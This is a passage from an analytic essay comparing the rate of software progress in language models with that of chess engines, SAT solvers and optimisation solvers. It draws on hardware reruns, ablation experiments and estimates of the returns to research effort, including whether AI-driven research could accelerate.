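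Ho thought this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast estimates, because models also improve at tasks their developers didn't tune them for. If the true gain were a doubling each year, the historical pace of mixed integer solvers, tuning would have to inflate it fivefold every year to produce a measured tenfold gain, which seems like too much. But the low end of Ho's interval is already a doubling, so language models might be improving no faster than those solvers even if tuning hasn't inflated the estimate.

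A single capability score also hides differences between skills. On the index in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score in September 2026 and set a record in mathematics, but it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The estimated rate of improvement could therefore differ between mathematics and programming, even for the same models over the same months.

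The largest gap in the data is on post-training, the techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from these techniques. Companies publish too little about the compute they use for post-training for anyone to estimate a reliable trend. Anthropic has given an informal figure of threefold a year without explaining it.

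Leaving out post-training makes the older estimates too low as measures of total progress. Newer estimates are too high when they count the improvement from post-training but not the compute it used. Scher believed that post-training used less than 10 percent as much compute as initial training for most models in the data, but much more for a few, such as Grok 4.

### General systems that overtook specialised ones

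Contests between general and specialised systems avoid some of these problems because both try the same task. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017 that could learn chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules by playing against itself. Within hours of training, the chess version was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess engine that programmers had been refining for about nine years.

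Critics complained that DeepMind had used an old version of Stockfish with unfavourable settings. In a longer match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest.

Stockfish, the specialised program, later caught up by borrowing from Leela Chess Zero, a more general program that volunteers had built as an open version of AlphaZero's method. Leela beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer championship in 2019. The next year, Stockfish's programmers added a neural network of a kind first used in shogi programs, small enough to run quickly on ordinary processors. This raised Stockfish's rating by roughly 80 to 100 Elo points, about two years' progress at the historical rate, and it regained the lead. The programmers later trained the network partly on data from Leela and removed their hand-written rules for judging positions.

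AlphaZero's few hours of training are weak evidence of the rate of software progress, because DeepMind used thousands of specialised chips and its researchers had already spent years on earlier Go programs. Only AlphaZero's training method was general, since each trained copy played a single game. AlphaZero is good evidence that a general learning method can beat careful hand-written rules, as Sutton argued, but we can't infer from it whether a program that handles every task improves faster than a program for one.

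More spending can also let a general system overtake a specialised one even if its software improves no faster. In the earlier example, a general program needs 100 times as much compute as its specialised rival, and both double their efficiency every year. If the general program's developers use five times as much compute each year and the rival's budget stays the same, the general program catches up in less than three years.

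The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students attempt six difficult problems, is a more recent case. In 2024, DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. People first translated the problems into a formal language that a computer could check. Together the systems solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

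In 2025, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit. According to Ho and Berg, OpenAI had developed general techniques for improving models on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Google DeepMind had also done some specialised preparation, giving its model a selection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some advice on Olympiad questions.

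The best AI score therefore rose by seven points in a year. But the problems were different each time, and we don't know how much compute most of the systems used, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better software and how much from longer training or more time spent on each answer. DeepMind's specialised systems might also have reached 35 points if the company had kept developing them separately. General models became good enough to replace them within a year, but we can't estimate a doubling time for either kind from the contest results.

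## Old and new methods run under the same conditions

The Olympiad scores don't separate the effect of better software from the effects of longer training and more time per answer. If an old program and a new one are both still available, they can be run on the same computer, where any difference in their results must come from the software. Running one program on an old computer and a new one shows what the hardware contributed. Most historical records require more guesswork. Grace, for example, estimated hardware's effect and subtracted it. Thompson and colleagues used statistics to estimate that computing power accounted for 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration.

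Programmers design software for the machines of their own time, which still complicates the comparison. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would deal with this. He divided progress in chess into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers, and proposed two matches. In one, the old engine runs on the computer it was designed for, and the tester finds how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. In the other, the new engine runs on the computer it was designed for, and the tester finds how much compute the old engine needs to catch up.

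Suppose the new engine can beat the old engine on the old computer with a hundredth of the compute. To compete with the new engine running on the new computer, however, the old engine would need 10,000 times that computer's power. Better software is then worth a factor of 100 at the old engine's level of play. The factor of 10,000 also includes the new engine's adaptation to bigger computers.

### SAT solvers twenty years apart

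In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared new solvers on an old computer with old solvers on a new one. The old solvers dated from 1996 to 2003 and the new ones from 2016 to 2019. The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999, and the new one was a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
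|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average of three | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average of three | 94 | 191 |
| At least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| At least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

On average, the new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new one. Each group of three solved 124 problems, counting every problem that at least one of the three solved. Two decades of better software therefore helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. This is more favourable to software than Grace's competition results, but a count of solved problems doesn't measure how much faster the solvers became.

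The gains from software and hardware also depended on each other. By the table's "at least one" count, new software alone added 37 problems, new hardware alone added 37, and the two together added 111, so a third of the total gain required running the new solvers on the new computer. The true dependence may be stronger, because 198 is almost the maximum score.

Some of the newest software seems to have been tuned for new machines. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one. The slightly older Glucose solved 106 on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they suspected that MapleSat19's data structures and its tuning for modern hardware were responsible.

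They also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote to illustrate methods from different periods, without optimizing them for particular hardware. The older method tries a value and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It solved six problems on the old computer and four on the new one. The later method also records what caused each contradiction to avoid repeating the mistake. It solved 31 problems on the old computer and 98 on the new one, so its advantage was clearly larger on the new computer.

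But the pattern reversed when a preprocessor simplified the formulas first. The number of problems solved then rose from four to 45 for the older method and from 31 to 104 for the later one, so the later method's advantage shrank from almost eightfold to little more than twofold. Whether a method gains from bigger computers can depend on what else is in the program.

The choice of problems probably favoured the old solvers. Fichte and colleagues wanted problems that old solvers and old hardware could at least attempt, so they rejected many recent competition problems as too large. They also limited each solver to 512 megabytes of memory and left out solvers that use many processors at once.

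### Two decades of linear and integer programming

Ho and colleagues cite a fiftyfold speedup for mixed integer solvers from another rerun, *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022). Koch's team ran commercial solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same eight-core computer and compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one on each problem. The new solvers were only about nine times faster at linear programming.

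To measure the speedup from hardware, they ran the old software on both a Pentium III and the new computer. The new computer was about 20 times faster on average, although the speedup varied widely between problems. If speed had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, the new computer would have been about 1,000 times faster. Chips gained far more transistors, but much of that growth went into extra cores, which old solvers mostly couldn't use.

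By these figures, linear programming software doubled in speed every 6.3 years over the 20 years, mixed integer software every 3.5 years and hardware every 4.6 years. Linear programming software doubled 73 percent as often as hardware, which is within Grace's range of 50 to 100 percent, and mixed integer software doubled 1.3 times as often as hardware. Both kinds of software improved much more slowly than CPLEX did between 1991 and 2007, when Grace found that its speed doubled yearly.

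The fiftyfold figure is low partly because it covers only the 105 of 339 problems that the old solvers could finish within 24 hours. In the newest collection of test problems, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 even on the new computer. The new solvers typically finished those 149 in under two minutes.

Koch and colleagues advise against turning these failures into a speedup because the result depends on the time limit. Dividing a day by the new solvers' typical time gives a factor of 830. By changing the limit and the penalty for an unsolved problem, they could get overall speedups from 37 to 8,125. The solvers became about 50 times faster on problems that were already manageable and can now solve many others, but no single number describes both kinds of progress fairly.

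Developers had spent years tuning their products on these collections of problems, which pushes the fiftyfold figure up. The new solvers' ability to use all eight cores also raises it, so some of the gain that Koch and colleagues attribute to software belongs in Christiano's category of adaptation to bigger computers.

### Chess engines on slower machines

Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, ran part of the experiment a year before Christiano proposed it. For *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke slowed Stockfish 8, a chess engine from 2016, by limiting the number of positions it could examine. At speeds that matched a home computer from 1994, it still played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM had needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat Kasparov in 1997.

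That estimate relied on general ratings of processor speed. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke instead used Stockfish's speed measured on old processors, which moved the date to 1997. Engines of the time reached Kasparov's level on home computers only around 2006, so better software made up for about ten years of hardware progress.

The experiment also helps explain why Grace's sources disagreed so much about the value of a faster processor. Halving the number of positions Stockfish could examine per move lowered its rating by 14 Elo points when it started from 17.5 million positions, and by 335 points when it started from about 8,500. Any estimate of hardware's share of progress in chess therefore depends on how fast the computers already were.

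In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke tested the other direction by giving an old engine more compute. Stockfish 3 from 2013 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13 from 2021. That is five doublings in eight years, or one about every 19 months. Good home processors became about eight times faster over the same period, which is three doublings. In Elo points, the faster hardware closed between 30 and 50 percent of the gap, depending on the rating list. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

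Older engines were harder to compare. Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish on the same modern computer, so the results give almost no information about how much more compute it would need to equal Stockfish.

These chess tests also leave out the compute that developers used before the game began. Stockfish 13, for instance, includes a neural network that its programmers trained in advance. One reader of Christiano's post gave an example from Go, where the program KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while barely searching ahead. Older programs couldn't reach that level even on large clusters. The reader argued that this progress came mainly from new hardware, which had made it practical to train the network. If a test counted only the compute used during play, nearly all of this progress would be attributed to software.

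### Rebuilding older language models

Researchers usually measure a language model's efficiency by the compute used to train it, so a rerun means training models again with older methods. Gundlach and colleagues did this with very small models, starting with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They swapped one component at a time for an alternative and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Such experiments, which remove a component to measure what it contributed, are called ablations.

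Most changes had little effect. A newer way of representing the order of words reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, which shapes the signals inside the network, reduced it by a factor of 1.17. Different schedules for adjusting the size of the training steps changed the compute needed by less than 5 percent. Moving the step that rescales the numbers inside the network produced the largest gain from a single component, a factor of 1.87.

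Together, these modest gains produce less than their product. The modern model was measured to be 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM design, while multiplying all the individual gains, including the one from switching to a transformer, gives 21.7 times.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the difference by comparing a language model to a car. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Likewise, an old component may perform worse in a modern language model than it did in its original setting, which makes its modern replacement look more valuable than it is. Koch and colleagues describe similar interactions in solvers. One step that removes variables can let another step remove more, and when a programmer switches off one component, others may partly make up for it.

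Larger gains appeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared whole designs at different scales. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a compressed memory of what came before. A transformer can compare each word directly with all the earlier words in the passage. For both designs, the team subtracted the part of the prediction error that no model could avoid and measured how quickly the rest fell as training compute, *C*, increased:

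LSTM error ∝ *C*<sup>−0.067</sup>

transformer error ∝ *C*<sup>−0.093</sup>

To match an LSTM trained with compute *C*, a transformer needs compute proportional to *C*<sup>0.067/0.093</sup>, or about *C*<sup>0.72</sup>. The transformer's efficiency gain is therefore proportional to *C*<sup>0.28</sup>, so each tenfold increase in *C* nearly doubles it. By contrast, restoring the older versions of four transformer components at once barely changed how quickly the error fell with compute.

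The other scale-dependent improvement was Chinchilla rebalancing, named after a 2022 DeepMind model. It means increasing model size and training data in equal proportion as compute grows, whereas earlier advice had put most of the extra compute into size. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas. They assumed that developers had followed the old advice and then the new, but it is unclear whether this is true for many models.

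They then extended their results to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gave an estimated 352-fold gain and the rebalancing a 3.7-fold gain. Everything else gave a 2.6-fold gain, including a twofold gain taken from other studies of models that use only part of their network for each word. The combined gain was about 3,360-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the same period, 2012 to 2023.

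Because these gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues used logarithms to work out the share from each source. The two scale-dependent improvements together gave a gain of 1,309 times:

log 1,309 / log 3,360 ≈ 0.88

On a logarithmic scale, two changes accounted for 88 percent of the estimated progress, and most of that came from the transformer. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a few ideas could matter far more than the rest, as long as developers also have the compute to benefit from them.

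### Why there is no single rate

At 10<sup>16</sup> operations, a tiny training run by current standards, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 may have been only about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with a 32-fold gain from a decade of hardware progress at the pace of Moore's law. By this measure, software improved more slowly than hardware for small language models but far more quickly for large ones.

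The comparison with hardware is less secure than it looks, because the factor of 20 leaves out better data and better tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces for the model to read. When Gundlach and colleagues added rough figures for both from other studies, their total for still smaller training runs was a factor of about 76, well ahead of hardware.

The measured rate also depends on which old method serves as the baseline. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example. Suppose developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then change nothing except the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage over an LSTM is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as it was at the scale of 2018, someone using the LSTM as a baseline will calculate that software improved tenfold in seven years, or about 39 percent a year, even though nobody improved it in that time.

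Gundlach and colleagues made the same calculation with more realistic figures. They considered a series of modern transformers that use only part of their network for each word, and assumed that training compute grew about fourfold a year. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grew by 63 percent a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stayed at about twofold.

Both answers are correct. The 63 percent figure describes how quickly someone who had kept using LSTMs would have fallen behind. It would be a poor predictor of progress if compute stopped growing, because in this example all of the yearly gain comes from growth in compute. This is the best experimental evidence that progress in general-purpose software can depend on growth in hardware.

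The evidence still rests on very small models. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the models read passages of only 128 tokens (words or parts of words). The team measured LSTMs and transformers at around 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the lines to more than 100,000 times as many operations. A small error in the slopes therefore produces a very large error in the estimate. When the team varied the difference between the slopes by 25 percent in each direction, the estimated total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, which includes Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000.

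LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. The exact multipliers are therefore doubtful. When the team varied the slopes, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so that conclusion is more reliable than the total of 3,360.

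### Better data as the main source of progress

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data. They judged their models by how well the models predicted text from one fixed collection, which doesn't allow a fair comparison between models trained on different collections. A model trained on text similar to the test collection would have an advantage even if its training data was no better in general.

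Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, avoided this problem by testing their models on ten sets of fairly easy questions. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published method for building and training a language model and a public collection of training text. They trained models with different combinations of method and data, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7.

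The 2019 training data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, collections drew on pages scraped from across the internet, and some of their makers had trained programs to predict which pages would improve a model.

Here too, the gains overlapped. Without overlap, the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 times would multiply to 44, but the model with both the newest method and the newest data improved on the 2019 model by only about 15 times over six years, or 1.57 times a year. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores at one compute budget. The lower joint gain suggests more overlap than that, although their scores were noisy and most combinations had only one training run.

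*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, reaches a similar conclusion with a rougher method. Its author guesses that improvements to the core methods since 2018, apart from the transformer, have made training less than ten times as efficient, or about 30 percent a year. As a check, the author considers nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 at about one 600th of the training cost. Cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, better data for 8, and closer fitting of the program to the hardware for 2.5. The author chose these factors so that they would multiply to 600.

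Beren Millidge had made the general argument earlier in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. The person who shared it on LessWrong expected progress to slow when developers ran out of data between 2028 and 2031, but later admitted misreading a paper's results on data's contribution.

The case for data is strongest for small models, and Patel and Han suspect it weakens at larger scales. A small model can learn only so much, so poor text does more harm. A large model may do better with a bigger collection of lower average quality than with many repetitions of a small, carefully chosen one. They also think the most important work on methods made larger training runs possible, for example by preventing failures partway through. Measuring efficiency at a fixed, small amount of compute cannot show that benefit.

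The two experiments are therefore compatible. Data may have contributed more than changes in method at small scales but less than the transformer at large scales, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Nobody has published a test of both together in large training runs. If data is the main source of progress, past rates may be hard to sustain. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested were selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering can improve a fixed archive only so far. Neither team tested text written by AI systems or by paid experts, which could extend the supply.

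The table gives the speed and compute comparisons as doubling times. It leaves out the SAT experiment because that experiment measured the number of problems solved.

| What improved | Period | Gain from software | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming solvers | About 2001–2020 | 9 times | 6.3 years |
| Mixed integer solvers | About 2001–2020 | 50 times | 3.5 years |
| Stockfish, in fast games | 2013–2021 | 32 times | 19 months |
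| Small language models, without better data | 2012–2023 | About 20 times | 2.5 years |
| Small language models, with better data | 2019–2025 | About 15 times | 18 months |
| Large language models, by extrapolation, without better data | 2012–2023 | 3,360 times | 11 months |

In small experiments, language models improved at rates similar to those of the special-purpose programs. Their faster improvement in the observational estimates may come largely from scale and from techniques, such as reasoning training, that these experiments didn't include. The controlled results still provide no evidence that general-purpose software improves more slowly.

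### Whether special-purpose programs also need growing hardware

If solvers and chess engines depended on bigger computers as much as language models do, that dependence wouldn't make progress in general-purpose software harder to speed up than progress in special-purpose software. The reruns show that solvers and chess engines do depend on bigger computers to some extent. In the SAT experiment, the new software solved 37 more problems than the old software on the old computer, and 74 more on the new one. In chess, Hippke found that Stockfish 8's lead over older engines shrank on the slowest machines, where no method can do much.

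Leela, which uses AlphaZero's more general method, depended on hardware more than Stockfish 8 did. To play at about 3,000 Elo on ordinary 1990s processors, it needed roughly twice as much compute as Stockfish 8, and the oldest machines might not have had enough memory to run it. Both programs only play chess, so the difference comes from how they work rather than how many tasks they can do. Still, it suggests that learned methods lose more performance than hand-written ones when computing power is scarce. General-purpose software now relies almost entirely on learned methods.

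Mixed integer solvers improved most on difficult problems. An earlier study that Koch and colleagues cite compared the 1997 and 2002 versions of CPLEX. The newer version was about 12 times faster overall, but 528 times faster on problems that had taken the old one more than 27 hours. The transformer's advantage is likewise larger in training runs that use more computation.

But faster hardware could not replace the new methods. When allowed a day per problem instead of two hours, the old solvers finished only 14 more problems on the new computer. A computer 12 times faster would have helped no more than the extra time did. Koch and colleagues point out that most new methods reduce the number of possibilities a solver has to examine, while new chips mainly let it examine more of them at once. They conclude that hardware and software no longer support each other as they once did. They also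 report that software still improved significantly with each new release, although speedups from hardware had mostly stopped. This counts against Hanson's prediction that slower hardware progress would slow progress in algorithms, at least for these solvers.

More computing power can also matter during development, because developers have to test new methods. According to Hippke, Stockfish's programmers judge most changes by playing thousands of very fast games, since long games would take too much computing time. They could therefore miss a change that helps only in long games. For a language model, the equivalent of a long game is a large training run. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a scale-dependent method may look unremarkable in a small experiment, or even worse than the old method, so researchers with little compute may never find out that it works.

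## How much progress extra research effort buys

Running old and new programs on the same computer shows how much the software improved, but not how many people it took to improve it. To find out whether extra effort achieves less in general-purpose software than in special-purpose software, we have to compare each field's progress with the growth in its research effort.

### A formula for research progress

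The economist Charles Jones introduced a formula for this in 1995 to describe how research raises a country's productivity. Forecasters now apply it to software:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *θ* *A*<sup>−*β*</sup> *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>

Here *A* is the software's efficiency and *t* is time, so the left side is efficiency's growth rate, such as 50 percent a year. *E* is the research effort at time *t*, for example the number of researchers, and *θ* is a constant that sets the overall pace.

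The other two symbols describe how hard research is. *λ* measures how much adding effort at a given time speeds up progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate if *λ* is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if *λ* is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. *β* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If *β* is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort can achieve.

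The returns to research effort are *r* = *λ*/*β*. To see why, we can solve the equation between a starting time 0 and a later time *T*:

*A*(*T*)<sup>*β*</sup> − *A*(0)<sup>*β*</sup> = *βθ* ∫ *E*<sup>*λ*</sup> d*t*

If the starting efficiency is small enough to ignore, doubling each year's effort multiplies the right side by 2<sup>*λ*</sup>, which multiplies *A* by 2<sup>*λ*/*β*</sup>, or 2<sup>*r*</sup>. The software becomes about 1.8 times as efficient if *r* = 0.83 and about 2.7 times as efficient if *r* = 1.44.

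If *λ* is 1, only total effort matters, so doubling the staff achieves as much as letting the same staff work for twice as long. If *λ* is below 1, doubling the staff achieves less than doubling the time.

### Why 1 is an important value

People who forecast AI development pay most attention to whether *r* is above 1. Suppose AI systems do all the research on their own software, using a fixed stock of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort is proportional to efficiency. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* writes this as *E* = *cA*, where *c* is the amount of computing power. The formula then becomes

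(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *θ* *c*<sup>*λ*</sup> *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>

If *λ* is larger than *β*, which means *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. If *r* is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate.

In an example from Forethought, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and it takes two papers to double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. Doubled efficiency then provides two researchers. If the second doubling requires three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings are faster still. If it requires six papers, they need three months, and later doublings are slower. Research becomes harder in both cases, but the number of papers required grows faster than the number of researchers only in the second. The corresponding values of *r* are about 1.7 and 0.6.

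General-purpose software could exceed this threshold and still be harder to speed up than special-purpose software. For example, language models could have an *r* of 1.5, which is enough for progress to accelerate in this simple model, and still respond less to effort than solvers with an *r* of 3.

### What the Stockfish record shows

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated *r* for several kinds of software. Their best data came from the chess engine Stockfish, because its developers publish both its progress and the tests behind it. They had 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency, starting in 2013, which they calculated by converting gains in Elo rating into the extra computing power that would have produced the same gain. They counted about 99 points as a doubling of computing power.

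They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, a system that spreads trial games over many computers to check proposed changes. They then fitted the formula with random variation added, which had to allow for sudden jumps such as the one the neural network caused in 2020.

The best fit was *r* = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The chess data are good enough to also estimate *λ* and *β* separately, at about 0.39 and 0.48. With that *λ*, doubling daily tests speeds up progress by about 31 percent. Running ten times as many speeds it up by a factor of about 2.5, which is far too little to make up for a tenth of the time. Sandberg and Shulman's guess that 10,000 people working for one year could not beat 1,000 working for ten is therefore consistent with the results even for a chess engine.

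A much simpler method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, which gives 0.55/0.23, or about 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

Estimating *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort works when both have settled into steady exponential growth, but it can fail badly otherwise. If ten people work on a program throughout its history, their effort doesn't grow, so any improvement in the program makes the estimate infinite. With the fitted *r*, 23 percent annual growth in testing could sustain only about 19 percent annual growth in efficiency in the long run. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, so on this account its developers were still using up the easier improvements.

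Even the fitted value is less certain than its standard error suggests. Hippke's experiments showed that the Elo gain from doubling an engine's speed depends heavily on how fast it already runs. In the formula, *r* is inversely proportional to the number of Elo points assumed per doubling. With 60 points, the figure Grace found on chess forums, *r* would be about 1.4 instead of 0.83.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. A statistical test gave good evidence that efficiency and testing were linked (*p* = 0.004). But programmers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, so some of the tests could be a result of progress rather than a cause. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this but did not find one.

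### Solvers, image classifiers and game-playing programs

Erdil and colleagues had much less data for the other kinds of software. The table gives their results, along with 2<sup>*r*</sup>, the factor by which efficiency rises when cumulative effort doubles. It includes the US economy for comparison. The reinforcement learning programs mostly play games.

| Area | *r* | Uncertainty | Efficiency gain from doubling effort | *r* by dividing growth rates |
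|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 | 1.2 times | 0.27 |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | 1.8 times | 2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90% interval) | 2.1 times | 1.51 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90% interval) | 2.7 times | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90% interval) | 3.0 times | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90% interval) | 12 times | 4.17 |

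At face value, extra research effort yields the most progress in SAT solvers and the least in chess. But the estimates for linear programming, vision, reinforcement learning and SAT each rest on a single data point for progress, an average doubling time. The team combined it with broad starting assumptions about the formula. Those assumptions alone gave *r* a median of 1 and a 90 percent interval of 0.03 to 37.5. The data narrowed the interval considerably, though the median for linear programming hardly moved.

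The assumptions also treated steady exponential growth as the typical case, where dividing the growth rates gives the right answer. This helps explain why the medians for these four areas are fairly close to the simple estimates. Stockfish had enough data to move its estimate far from the simple one. If we compare all five kinds of software by dividing growth rates, Stockfish moves from last place to second. Its low position in the table may therefore be due more to the quality of its data than to chess itself.

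Another problem with the estimate for SAT solvers is that its two-year doubling time is an assumption. Erdil and colleagues based it on the finding by Fichte and colleagues that software had helped at least as much as hardware, and assumed that hardware doubled in power every two years. Grace's competition records suggest a doubling time between a little over three years and about six and a half. Dividing those slower rates of progress by the same growth in effort gives an *r* between about 1.3 and 2.5 instead of 4.17. Her records cover a shorter period, so they don't settle the matter, but they show how much the SAT estimate depends on the assumed doubling time.

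The measures of effort also differ. For Stockfish the measure is tests, and for the other four kinds of software it is the number of people who published papers on the subject, according to OpenAlex, a database of academic work. An author who wrote one paper counts as much as someone who worked on solvers all year. Programmers at companies that sell solvers may not publish. If the number of these programmers grew faster than the number of authors, the true *r* is lower than the estimate.

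Efficiency also means something different in each area. For solvers and chess engines, it means how little computation the finished program needs; for vision, how little computation training needs; and for reinforcement learning, how little practice the program needs. Doubling efficiency in one area is not obviously equivalent to doubling it in another.

Image classifiers doubled in efficiency more than eight times as often as linear programming solvers. But the growth rates behind the simple estimates imply that the number of authors in computer vision also grew nearly nine times as fast as the number in linear programming, so dividing the growth rates gives similar values of *r* for the two fields. Fast progress in machine learning may be due in large part to the growing number of researchers, which doubling times alone don't show.

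The estimate for the US economy shows that such data can be less informative than they look. Economists have yearly figures from 1948 to 2014, but productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that the 66 data points are only about as useful as three for separating *λ* from *β*. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect, and their estimate of 0.25 depends on assuming that it had some. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had earlier estimated 0.32, also by making an assumption about *λ*.

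### Estimates for language models

In its March 2025 report, Forethought estimated that *r* for AI software was roughly 1 to 4. It started from the vision estimate of 1.4 and cited a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI, which suggested that the value for language models was at least as high. It then allowed for gains that the vision data leave out, such as better post-training and entirely new abilities. Forethought judged that each of these might multiply *r* by up to 2, but it did not measure either effect.

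A rough calculation for algorithms in general also supported the upper end. The median textbook algorithm improved by 28 percent a year, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7 percent a year, which gives an *r* of 4. Forethought rightly advised readers to treat this estimate with particular caution, because it depends on problem size. The 28 percent is Sherry and Thompson's median for problems of size one billion. With their medians for problems of size one million and one thousand, the same division gives about 2 and 0.9.

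In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for language models in two ways. First, they used Erdil and colleagues' method, measuring effort by the number of papers on language processing and deep learning. The median estimate was higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning, and the 90 percent interval lay above 1, but the intervals for the three fields overlapped a great deal.

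A count of papers misses most of the unpublished work inside companies, as well as ideas from other fields. The transformer, for example, uses a kind of connection between layers that owes much to vision research. Ho and Whitfill therefore based their other estimate on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They guessed that computing power accounted for about two thirds of research costs and used this share to weight the two growth rates. For software progress, they used the familiar estimate of threefold a year.

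In logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into addition, the calculation is

growth in effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

*r* = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The weights here assume that doubling both staff and computing power doubles the effective effort. The result is close to the fitted value for Stockfish, but it comes from dividing growth rates, a method that gave an estimate almost three times too high for Stockfish. An error in the other direction is also likely, because OpenAI uses ideas from universities and other companies, where effort has probably grown more slowly than at OpenAI. Counting that outside effort would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise *r*.

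Uncertainty about the rate of software progress matters even more. In February 2026, Ho argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that many estimates of *r* were too low because they assumed threefold software progress a year, when tenfold was a better guess. Ho expected the correction to raise *r* several-fold, but if growth in effort stays the same, *r* rises only by a factor of ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. The OpenAI estimate would rise from 0.96 to about 2.0. With Ho's full range of 2 to 50 times a year, it could be from 0.6 to 3.4.

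Ho also gave a reason why the estimates might be much too high. The formula has no term for efficiency gains that come only from using the transformer in bigger training runs, so it attributes them to research effort. Ho didn't estimate the size of this correction, and thought the net effect of the two corrections was unclear.

Correcting for scale would probably lower *r* more for language models than for image classifiers, but this is a guess. Solvers have also improved most on large problems, so a fair comparison would need the same correction for them.

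### Whether researchers also need more computers

Most of these estimates measure research effort by counting people or papers. But AI researchers spend much of their time running experiments, and their computing power has grown along with the number of researchers. If the experiments produced most of the progress, hiring more people without buying more computers would achieve much less than *r* implies.

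A common way to combine the two is to multiply them, with a power for each. If *L* is the amount of research labour and *K* is the computing power for experiments, Ho and Whitfill's cost shares give roughly

effective effort = *L*<sup>1/3</sup> × *K*<sup>2/3</sup>

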